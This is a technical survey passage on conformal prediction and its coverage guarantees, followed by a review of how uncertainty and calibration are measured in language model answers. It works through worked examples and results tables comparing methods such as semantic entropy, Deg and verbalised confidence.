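For this reason, Bellotti and Zhao overstate the result when they interpret John Smith's set to mean that he has B or D with 95% probability. The proof shows that the procedure succeeds for 95% of patients on average. If John is a child or has an unusual history, the chance that his set contains the correct diagnosis could be much lower.

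Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual, meaning for every exact combination of symptoms and measurements. Nguyen and colleagues trace the main results to Lei and Wasserman in 2014 and to Barber and colleagues in 2021. If a method that predicts blood pressure had this guarantee for any data, the guarantee would still hold after we changed the blood pressures of all patients within a tiny distance of one exact combination of measurements to some arbitrary value. The calibration data almost certainly contain no such patient, so the method would give the same interval as before, and that interval would usually have to contain the arbitrary value. Since we could have chosen any value, the interval would have to be wide enough to contain any value.

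The argument depends on the patient being unlike anyone in the calibration data. Guarantees are possible for groups because they contain many cases. The simplest approach is to calibrate separately for each group, which would bring both adults and children to 90% coverage, usually with smaller sets for adults and larger ones for children. Developers can also calibrate separately for each true label, so that a rare disease gets the same coverage as a common one. But a group with only eight calibration cases gets the full list of labels at α = 0.1.

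Gibbs and colleagues developed a more flexible version whose guarantee holds for overlapping groups and for a chosen family of changes in the population. This guarantee is stronger than an overall average but weaker than one for each individual. Ashby and colleagues observe of a related method that such guarantees are limited by the features the developer chooses. If the developer leaves out age, coverage could still be poor for children.

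### When the data change

Exchangeability fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a lender that builds a credit model on its existing cardholders, who are mostly older men, and then applies it to new applicants who are younger and more often women. Even if the kinds of applicant stay the same, their behaviour can change over the years.

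Weighting can correct for covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Each calibration case's weight is the frequency of such cases in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is set to infinity because its true score is unknown.

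Suppose a clinic calibrated its model on 98 adults and 2 children, but 40% of its new patients are children. Each child gets a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20 and each adult about 0.61, so the calibration cases have a total weight of 100. For a new adult, the threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of about 100.6. For a new child, the total is 120, and the calibration cases make up only 83% of it. No finite threshold reaches 90%, so the prediction set contains every possible label. This caution is reasonable because two children are hardly enough to calibrate on, but the set doesn't help the doctor rule out any label.

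The weights also have to be right, and developers usually have to estimate them. Podkopaev and Ramdas adapted the idea to label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but look the same as before, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. Barber and colleagues later dropped the requirement to know the kind of shift. They showed that coverage falls only a little if the violation of exchangeability is small, though someone still has to judge whether it is.

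Adaptive conformal inference, due to Gibbs and Candès, gives up on modelling the shift and reacts to errors instead. After each case, the program learns whether the set contained the true answer and adjusts the error rate it will use next:

α(next) = α(now) + γ(α − e)

Here α is the target error rate, e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.02, one miss lowers the working rate by 0.018, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises the rate by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one miss.

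This rule controls the long-run error rate for any sequence of data. If the working rate falls below zero, the program returns every label and can't miss, so the working rate rises. If it goes above one, the program returns an empty set and must miss, so it falls. The working rate therefore never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1. Its net change equals γ times the accumulated difference between target and actual errors, so that difference can't keep growing. With these settings and a starting rate of 10%, the share of misses must be within 4.6 percentage points of the target over 1,000 cases and within half a point over 10,000.

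However, a long-run rate can hide bad periods, because months of unnecessarily large sets can offset many misses in a week when the data change abruptly. Nguyen and colleagues expect the sets to be efficient only when the departure from exchangeability is moderate, as in a slow drift.

### Controlling errors other than a missing answer

Conformal risk control limits the average of any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour that an image model misses, provided that the loss never increases as the developer makes the system more cautious. The rule is to choose the least cautious setting for which

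(sum of the losses on the n calibration cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The "+ 1" in the sum is the worst possible loss for the new case. With 99 scans and a limit of 10%, the losses may add up to at most 9, so the average share missed on the calibration scans must be no more than 9.1%. Ordinary conformal prediction is the case where the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. With 19 cases and α = 0.1, the rule allows only one miss, which again gives the 18th smallest score.

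Many useful error measures do not consistently rise or fall as a threshold is raised. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is above some threshold, and the developer wants at most 10% of those answers to be wrong. Raising the threshold may increase the error rate if the answers it removes happened to be right. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for such measures the basic rule can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount.

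In his article for the theme issue, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability. If the developer could choose the setting using all n + 1 cases, including the new one, and kept their average loss below α, exchangeability would imply that the expected loss on the new case is also below α. But the developer has only n cases. Let β be the most that the average loss rises when the developer leaves out each case in turn and tests it with a setting chosen from the others. The real procedure then keeps the expected loss below α + β. For losses that move in one direction, β is zero under the basic rule, which recovers the original theorem.

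For an arbitrary loss, the worst-case bound is loose. With 1,000 independent calibration cases, 101 possible settings and a 10% target, Angelopoulos's formula guarantees only about 17.5%. His experimental results were much closer to their targets. In one, he used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to calibrate when an image classifier should abstain, so that 90% of the answers it gave would be right. The estimated β was 0.006, and accuracy was very slightly below 90% without a correction for β and slightly above 90% with the correction. In a test on images of polyps, where the loss was the share of the marked area that was not polyp, β was about 0.00007 and the correction made no visible difference.

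An older method, Learn-then-Test, withheld more answers in both experiments, but its guarantee is stronger. It limits the error rate for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw, whereas Angelopoulos's method controls the average over all of them. He also estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and acknowledges that nobody has yet proved a guarantee for that estimate. The estimate seems to work well, but the theorem doesn't fully cover the corrected method when it relies on it.

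The same theory covers corrections with several adjustable numbers. Angelopoulos applied it to COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Using 1,000 records, he fitted one adjustment for each of five overlapping groups (Black, white, Hispanic, male and female). Across 100 resamplings, this nearly eliminated the average gap between predicted and actual reoffending in every group. An average gap of zero is a weaker property than calibration within each group, because the score can still be too high for some members and too low for others.

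### Sets of answers from language models

Split conformal prediction applies directly to multiple-choice questions because answering them is ordinary classification. Open questions are harder because nobody can score every possible string of text, so most methods in Ashby and colleagues' review work with a sample of answers. The program asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and gives each group a score based partly on how often it came up. Developers set a threshold score using questions with known answers, and the program returns the groups that pass it.

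The frequencies only need to rank the answers, not estimate their true probabilities, which would take up to 9,604 samples per question to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. In the published results that Ashby and colleagues compared, methods relying on frequencies alone had lower coverage errors and smaller sets than those with access to the model's token probabilities. They had expected the frequency-based methods to do worse. One explanation is that token probabilities reflect wording as well as meaning, and are often overconfident. The reason remains uncertain because the results came from papers with different models and test conditions.

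Sampling creates a problem that ordinary classification doesn't have. If the model never produces the right answer, no threshold can put it in the set. A model whose samples include a right answer to 80% of questions can't reach 90% coverage unless some of its sets amount to "any answer at all". Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Conformal language modelling keeps sampling until a calibrated stopping rule is satisfied. If no version of the rule meets the target on the calibration questions, the system abstains on every question.
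- TRON and SAFER divide the risk between two stages. If the samples lack a right answer at most 5% of the time, and filtering then loses it at most 5% of the time, the total risk is at most 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 9.75%. SAFER abstains if even the largest permitted number of samples isn't enough.
- CPQ estimates how much probability remains on answers that haven't appeared. A classical estimate is the share of samples that occurred only once, so if 4 of 20 samples are one-offs, about 20% of the probability is still unseen.
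- COPU inserts the correct answer into the list of candidates if the model didn't produce it. That works in a test, but a deployed system doesn't know the correct answer, so the coverage measured this way may be too optimistic.

Like measured calibration, the guarantee depends on how researchers decide whether an answer is right. If their method is wrong 5% of the time, a proven 90% coverage still refers to answers that the method would accept, and the share that people would accept could be lower.

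Most of the measured results Ashby and colleagues collected are near their targets. The table gives approximate figures for five methods, including two designed for questions unlike those in the calibration set.

| Method | Questions | Target coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal language modelling | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70% | 75% |
| TRON | Trivia | 90% | 88.5% |
| SAFER | Trivia | 90% | 91.7% |
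| DS-CP | Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 90% | 92% |
| SConU | Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 90% | 99.5% |

DS-CP applies the weighting method to prompts. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a classifier to estimate how typical that meaning is of the new domain compared with the old one. The raw weights were often so unequal that the prediction sets included every option, so DS-CP replaces the new prompt's own weight with a more moderate number. This weakens the exact guarantee to a bound that depends on how much the two domains differ.

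In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier methods often fail to detect questions that violate exchangeability, in which case there is no limit on how often the sets miss. Their method compares the model's uncertainty on a new question with its uncertainty on the calibration questions, and filters out the new question if it is an outlier. Filtering out the questions on which the model is most uncertain should raise coverage on the rest, which may partly explain why SConU overshot its target by so much.

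These tests provide little evidence about the language models that most people use. Ashby and colleagues found that only 19% of the models in the 106 papers were closed, and none came from Anthropic. Many of the methods that don't need token probabilities, and so could work with closed models, had been tried mainly on GPT-3.5.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer may contain 20 statements, two of them false. Conformal factuality removes the doubtful statements, since offering several alternative versions of the answer would not help much. A program splits each answer into separate claims and gives every claim a confidence score. For each calibration answer, developers record the highest confidence of any false claim. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these values, and the program deletes from a new answer every claim that scores at or below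 the threshold. By the usual ranking argument, at least 90% of the edited answers contain no false claims.

This method can delete most of the claims in an answer. Ashby and colleagues report that, at a 90% target, it kept about 79% of the claims in short biographies but only about 26% in answers to medical questions. The threshold depends on the most convincing false claims, so if a model states some falsehoods with high confidence, the program has to delete most of the true claims as well. An answer with no claims left still counts as a success, because it contains no errors.

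Results again varied by group. The method reached 90% on the medical questions overall, but when researchers required 90% within particular groups, it fell two to three points short on both the medical questions and the biographies.

Deletion also damages reasoning, because removing one doubtful step from a mathematical solution can leave later steps without support, even though each remaining statement is true. A variant called coherent factuality records which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if the steps it needs are also kept. On competition mathematics, one scoring rule for this variant kept 29% more claims than another at a 99% target, which both met, but 11% fewer at a 90% target. People have to decide which steps a solution needs and which are too obvious to state, so the guarantee depends on their judgement.

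A third approach leaves the answers intact and selects which ones to release. Conformal alignment does this for chest X-ray reports written by a small language model, and sends the others to a person. A report counts as acceptable if it is similar enough to a human expert's. For each new report, the program computes

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration reports that scored at least as well)/(n + 1)

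If there were 99 calibration reports and three unacceptable ones scored at least as well as the new report, p would be 0.04. A low p is evidence that the new report is acceptable, and a standard statistical procedure sets the cutoff when there are many reports. With a limit of 25% unacceptable reports among those released, the measured share was 23.4%, and the system released about 60% of the acceptable reports. The method therefore stayed within its limit, but no hospital should want one in four released reports to be unacceptable. A stricter limit would leave more reports for people to check.

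### Whether the guarantee fails when it matters most

Advocates of conformal prediction often describe its reliability as guaranteed. Critics can reply that the guarantee holds when new cases resemble old ones but not in an epidemic, at a new hospital or under attack, when people most need to know whether to trust the model. Ashby and colleagues concede that language is "inherently sequential and non-exchangeable" and treat exchangeability, which the guarantee assumes, as a useful approximation.

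The prediction sets may also look normal when coverage has fallen. Suppose a new scanner distorts the images so that the model assigns the true label a probability below 28% in three cases out of ten. With the threshold from the earlier example, coverage falls to 70%. If the model is confidently wrong in those cases, the sets will be no larger than before, and the doctor will still see "B" with a stated coverage of 90%.

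Every method that uses past data to correct a model has this weakness, including temperature scaling, and conformal prediction assumes less than most. It doesn't need a correct statistical model or independent cases. Developers can also compute the scores from an ensemble, using a rule that enlarges the sets when the ensemble's members disagree. The sets may then grow on unfamiliar data, but they aren't guaranteed to grow enough. The objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer an uncalibrated model, though it does justify distrusting the word "guaranteed" in sales material, because buyers may check a guaranteed system less often than one whose limits are obvious.

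Bellotti and Zhao recommend measuring coverage in any case, since a programming mistake can break the guarantee as easily as a change in the data. If a system with a large calibration set is working as intended and its target error rate is 10%, it has only about a 1% chance of missing 18 or more of 100 new cases, so that many misses would be a strong warning. But the warning comes only after the errors have occurred and someone has found out the true answers.

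Conformal prediction can fail on rare emergencies even when exchangeability holds. If 2% of a hospital's patients are emergencies, the prediction sets could leave out the true diagnosis for all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall. Calibrating separately for emergencies would fix this if the hospital had enough past examples and could recognise an emergency before making the prediction.

The remedies for shift have similar conditions. Weighting requires developers to know how the population has changed, and the adaptive method requires true outcomes soon after each prediction. A weather service gets those outcomes the next day, but a bank that makes five-year loans may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. By then, the bank is using those outcomes to correct its prediction sets for a different group of applicants.

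## Estimating uncertainty in a language model's answers

Conformal prediction can turn almost any score into prediction sets with a coverage guarantee, but the sets are small enough to be useful only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Developers can start from the probability a classifier gives each label, but a language model has no fixed list of labels and produces a new probability distribution for every token. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that methods for classifiers can't be applied directly to language models.

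Their survey covers the most common use of such scores, detecting hallucinations. These are plausible statements that are false or that the text in the prompt doesn't support. A program scores each answer and flags it if the uncertainty is above a threshold. Unlike fact-checking, this doesn't require a search engine or a second source. Some methods score a particular answer, while others score the question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. A question-level score can warn users that the model is likely to be wrong but can't help them choose between two answers.

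### Where in the computation a method looks

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called hidden states, and updates them through dozens of layers. Several components in each layer add to the hidden states. The final hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token, and a program picks tokens to form an answer. Liang and colleagues group methods for estimating uncertainty by whether they use the components' contributions, the hidden states, the token probabilities or the answer's meaning.

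Each of these stages can be calculated from the one before it but not from the one after it, because many combinations of contributions add up to the same hidden state and many wordings share one meaning. A method that uses only meanings therefore can't recover what the earlier stages contained, although this matters only if the lost information is relevant to whether the answer is right.

Methods for estimating uncertainty require different levels of access to the model. Anyone who can send questions to a model can collect its answers and compare their meanings. Some companies also return token probabilities. Only people with the model's weights can read its hidden states.

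### Token and sequence probability

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It takes no extra computation, since the model already computes those probabilities to write the answer. However, it penalises longer answers, since every extra token lowers the product, even one that only repeats part of the question.

Taking the average per token (strictly, the geometric mean) removes this penalty, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token answer contains 19 routine tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.3. Its average is 0.93, which looks safer than an answer with every token at 0.9, although the model was close to guessing the date. Some methods, such as TokenSAR and MARS, give more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning. Another common score, mean token entropy, averages how spread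 out the whole distribution was at each step, rather than using only the chosen token's probability.

All these scores mainly measure how probable the wording is. An answer that can be phrased in many natural ways gets a low probability even if the model would give the same answer every time, and a falsehood common in the training data can get a high one.

### Asking the model about its answer

A program can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". This method, P(True), takes one extra request and needs access to token probabilities. It partly solves the wording problem, because the probability refers to a judgement about the answer rather than the chance of producing that exact text.

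Verbalised confidence needs even less access. The user asks the model to give its confidence as a probability or a phrase such as "almost certain". Liang and colleagues trace the approach to researchers who fine-tuned a model to state its confidence in 2022 and others who prompted for it in 2023. Developers have since trained models to do this better. SaySelf, for example, builds training examples from disagreements among a model's sampled chains of reasoning, then rewards high confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones.

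Verbalised confidence is typically too high. A stated "90%" is generated text like the rest of the reply, and the method doesn't ensure that it matches how often such answers are right. Some methods therefore combine the stated figure with other evidence. BSDetector also checks whether sampled answers agree in meaning, and DINCO has the model generate rival answers. Both lose the main advantage of verbalised confidence, which is that it takes only one request.

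### Agreement among sampled answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question when tokens are picked at random according to their probabilities. Agreement among ten such answers suggests that the model's uncertainty is low. This method works with any model because it needs only the text of the answers, but it takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, plus the work of comparing them.

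Counting shared words is a poor way to compare answers, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Liang and colleagues credit the method to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. Many readers know it from a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, who also described a version that doesn't need token probabilities.

For each pair of sampled answers, a small language model judges whether the first implies the second and the second implies the first. If both are true, the two answers go into the same group. The score is the entropy of the groups:

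H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k. The original version uses the total probability of the answers in each group instead of counting them. Suppose ten answers fall into three groups by meaning, with seven, two and one answers. The semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or 0.80 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

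If all ten answers have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is 0, even if each is worded differently. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, and wrongly suggest high uncertainty. But the semantic entropy is also 0 if all ten answers state the same falsehood. The method detects only differences in meaning between answers, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

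Ten samples also often miss rare meanings. A meaning with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing, so the measured entropy is usually too low. McCabe and colleagues proposed a correction for this in 2026.

Grouping can also introduce errors. "She was born in Leeds in 1950" implies "She was born in Leeds", but not the reverse, so the two go into separate groups even though they don't conflict. The problem is much worse for long answers because two paragraphs hardly ever imply each other completely. For long texts, methods such as LUQ compare individual sentences, while others split the text into claims and count how many sampled texts support each one.

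Graph measures treat each answer as a point and give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, instead of using all-or-nothing groups. Two of them, Deg and EigV, come from a 2024 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Deg is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, with similarities of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the average is (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.54, so Deg is 0.46, the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, have different meanings.

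EigV works like a count of meanings, but it can be a fraction. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities between answers, and equals 3 in the example. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 would count as 1.33 meanings.

The table compares the measures in four cases. In each one, the model has worded all ten answers differently.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
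|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three meanings, split 7, 2 and 1 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 3 |
| One meaning, true | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One meaning, false | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten meanings, all of them right | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

The second and third rows are identical, so none of these measures can distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. In the last row, they all indicate the greatest possible uncertainty even though every answer is right.

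### Probes trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, record the hidden states, label each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the label. Scoring a new answer then takes very little extra computation, because the model produces its hidden states anyway. Most of the effort comes earlier, in getting access to the weights and collecting labelled answers.

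Semantic entropy probes predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden state. To train one, developers sample many answers to each training question and use their semantic entropy as the target, so they don't need to label answers right or wrong. When the system is in use, the probe gives an estimate from a single run that would otherwise take ten samples. It can't be expected to correct the faults of semantic entropy, because it learns to reproduce them. Any probe may also do worse on questions unlike those in its training set, as other classifiers do.

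Probes could in principle detect errors that the model makes consistently. In the earlier mathematics example, where the sampled answers agreed but were wrong, Liang and colleagues found that the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. They then tested how much information from each stage of the computation adds to a probe, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Their first probe used only the meanings of the main answer and 20 sampled answers. Later probes added token probabilities, then hidden states, then the components' contributions.

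On trivia questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.871 with meanings alone to 0.884, 0.908 and 0.910. The gain was larger on PopQA, another set of factual questions, where adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.965. On multiple-choice exam questions, the total gain was only about 0.01 for any model. Hidden states helped most with errors to which the model had given a high probability, which other methods are most likely to miss.

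Every later probe kept the features from the 20 samples, so the experiment shows that hidden states add a little to sampling, but not that a probe could replace sampling. The probes also learned from labelled answers, an advantage that semantic entropy doesn't have. Even so, semantic entropy captured most of the information about correctness that the probe found in the meanings.

Some methods use attention, the part of each layer that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. The lookback ratio compares attention to the supplied document with attention to the text the model has already written, and a classifier uses this ratio to predict whether the document supports the answer. A supported answer can still be false if the document is wrong. Of the 159 papers in the survey, 146 test whether a score predicts correctness, and only 11 test whether it predicts that the prompt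 supports the answer.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Ou and colleagues compared 16 methods on trivia questions, school mathematics problems and 164 programming tasks, with the models answering directly instead of reasoning first. They averaged each method's rank over seven metrics and four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Deg and EigV ranked highest, followed by sequence probability and then by methods that ask the model to assess itself. According to the abstract, Deg and EigV "consistently outperform other UQ approaches", but the paper's trivia results are less consistent. The table shows the AUROC of five methods.

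| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Deg was clearly the best of the five on the Llama models, where P(True) was close to chance. On Qwen3-4B, P(True) and sequence probability beat Deg by about 0.1, and both need far less computation. On the programming tasks with Qwen3-4B, Deg scored 0.48, no better than chance, while BSDetector scored 0.76.

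The results for eccentricity, a third graph measure, make the overall ranking less reliable. Its AUROC on the trivia questions was between 0.26 and 0.37 for all four models. A useless score would be close to 0.5, so results this low suggest that the researchers read the measure in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give 0.63 to 0.74.

The methods also don't seem to have all been scored on the same answers. On mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy averaged across rejection rates was about 13% for P(True) and 2% for Deg, although P(True) had the lower AUROC. A gap that large would be impossible if the answers were the same, so some of the seven metrics partly measure how accurate the model was in each test.

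Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested whether the best method for estimating uncertainty depends on why the model is uncertain. They compared 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 wrote three versions of each question from a set with several known answers, and people then checked these versions and often edited them. One version had a single right answer. Another asked for any one of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third left out a detail needed to answer. This produced 539 questions of each type.

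They rejected up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 if the method does no better than rejecting at random and 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly. The table gives averages over the five models. In the last two columns, a model gets an ambiguous question right only by asking for clarification or declining to answer.

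| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

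Semantic density measures how much of the probability across sampled answers belongs to those close in meaning to the main answer. It was the best method on questions with one right answer, but not on the other types. Verbalised confidence had the second-best average on the single-answer questions, but its scores varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B scored 0.427 and 0.437.

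Sequence entropy averages the negative log probability of the sampled answers without grouping them by meaning. It performed almost exactly as well as semantic entropy on every type of question. Sequence probability, which needs no samples, trailed semantic entropy by at most 0.012. Grouping by meaning therefore helped little here, perhaps because the prompt asked for one short sentence, which leaves less room for different wordings.

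The two studies had different results for graph measures, with Deg ranking first in one but behind sequence probability in every column of the other. The second study used larger models and scored only the ranking of answers, while the first also scored calibration. The results described here don't cover models that write out long reasoning, although many of the strongest current models do. A developer who can get token probabilities should probably try sequence probability first and use ten samples only if they do clearly better on the developer's own questions.

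### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) that these methods fail when a question doesn't have a single answer. Goloburda and colleagues cite the paper's finding that performance can fall to nearly random in such cases. A request to name an animal that lives in the desert shows why. If a model gives equal probability to N right answers, each has a probability of 1/N, and the uncertainty score based on it is ln N. With five animals, the score is 1.61, the same as for a model that divides its probability equally among one right answer and four wrong ones. Sampling doesn't help, because the sampled answers differ in both cases.

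Goloburda and colleagues' results support a milder version of this criticism. When questions had several right answers, most methods still scored around 0.4, well above random. The effect also varied by model. The score for sequence probability hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B (0.594 to 0.585), rose slightly for Qwen-2.5-14B, and fell for Gemma-3-12B (0.564 to 0.461). The five-model averages imply that the average score for the two strongest models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, fell from about 0.60 to about 0.24.

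This could mean the problem gets worse as models improve, since a model that knows more right answers has more to choose from. But strong models make few mistakes. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the single-answer questions and 44 of the multiple-answer questions wrong, so a few errors could change its scores considerably.

One remedy is to ask the model whether a particular answer is right, instead of measuring how likely it was to choose that answer, but this depends on the model's ability to judge its own answers. A model can be sure that camels live in the desert even if it would often have named a scorpion when asked for a desert animal. In the comparison, the researchers tested this approach, called verbalised confidence, by showing each model its answer and asking for the probability that it was correct. Verbalised confidence had the largest drop of any method, from 0.611 to 0.262. It remained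 competitive for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity causes the opposite error. If a question leaves out an essential detail, a model may settle on one interpretation and give the same answer every time. The samples then agree and the token probabilities are high, so the estimated uncertainty is low. Goloburda and colleagues found that the estimates were lower in these cases than for ordinary wrong answers. Three of the five models they tested never asked for clarification, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time.

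Those rates probably make the models look worse than they are. The prompt told them to give only the answer, in one sentence, which discouraged them from asking questions. The marking was also strict. In one example that the researchers gave GPT-5, a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup became one about "all three of those tournaments in UEFA competition". A model that replied "Juventus" would have answered the intended question correctly but would be marked as failing.

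The criticism still applies to requests where a wrong guess about the meaning would do harm. Input Clarification addresses it by having a language model write several clarified versions of the question, then answering each one. If the answers differ between versions, the question needs clarifying, but if they differ between repeated attempts at the same version, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer. This method takes more computation than ordinary sampling and can only detect ambiguities that the model lists. Liang and colleagues count only three papers that test whether a score can identify questions of this kind.

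### How researchers mark the answers

The rule for marking answers right or wrong, which studies often leave unstated, affects AUROC as well as measured calibration. Liang and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on this problem, one by Santilli and colleagues and the other by Janiak and colleagues. The rule can favour one family of methods over another. For example, if the reference answer is "10 cents", an exact-match rule marks "$0.10" wrong. Semantic entropy puts both answers in the same group, so it can't predict which one will be marked right. Token probabilities might predict this, because they depend on the wording.

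Answer length can make a method look better than it is. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and answers are graded by F1 score, a common measure of word overlap that penalises both missing and extra words. The answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words are extra. With a pass mark of 0.3, the longer answer is marked wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers, so it would appear to have detected an error, but a word count would do just as well because both the low probability and the low F1 score result from length.

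Having a language model judge the meaning avoids much of this problem, at least for short factual answers. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and compared it with a person on 50 answers per model for each type of question. The two agreed on at least 98% of the answers for each type. The researchers also checked that each model's answers were similar in length across the three types, so length is unlikely to explain why the methods did worse on some of them. Length could still affect how the methods rank within a type. Long medical or legal answers are harder to judge because one answer can be partly right, and agreement on one-sentence trivia is weak evidence that a model can judge them well.

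Most studies also test only discrimination. Of the 146 papers that predict correctness, 81 report only how well the score ranks answers. A semantic entropy of 0.80 is not a probability, so developers still have to recalibrate such scores before showing them to users as probabilities. Any mistake in marking the answers will carry over into the recalibrated scores.

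## How well calibrated language models are, and why they guess

Researchers can check a language model's calibration by comparing the confidence percentages it outputs with its accuracy on questions with known answers. In tests published in 2026, calibration varied widely among commercial models and depended heavily on how hard the questions were.

### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 new multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. They keep the questions of this test, ConfidenceBench, private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact word at some point in a well-known book, and facts that only someone on the spot could know, such as the colour of a certain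 Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

The table shows the volunteer, the three models with the best Brier scores, and the five with the worst. The fourth column shows the Brier score each would have got by always stating a confidence equal to their overall accuracy.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
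|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
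| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score. Gemini got more questions right, but Claude's confidence was more informative, improving on a constant forecast by 0.079 compared with Gemini's 0.040. The volunteer improved on the constant forecast by 0.103, more than any model, and had the lowest ECE, but one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

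ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the bottom five did worse than calibrated random guessing, which scores 0.1875. That comparison is harsher than it sounds. Someone who picks among four options at random and always says 25% is usually wrong and easily predicts as much, so the score is low even though the answers are useless. Compared with a constant forecast at their own accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 about the same or slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all its answers came with a confidence close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word questions. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date is no assurance of good calibration.

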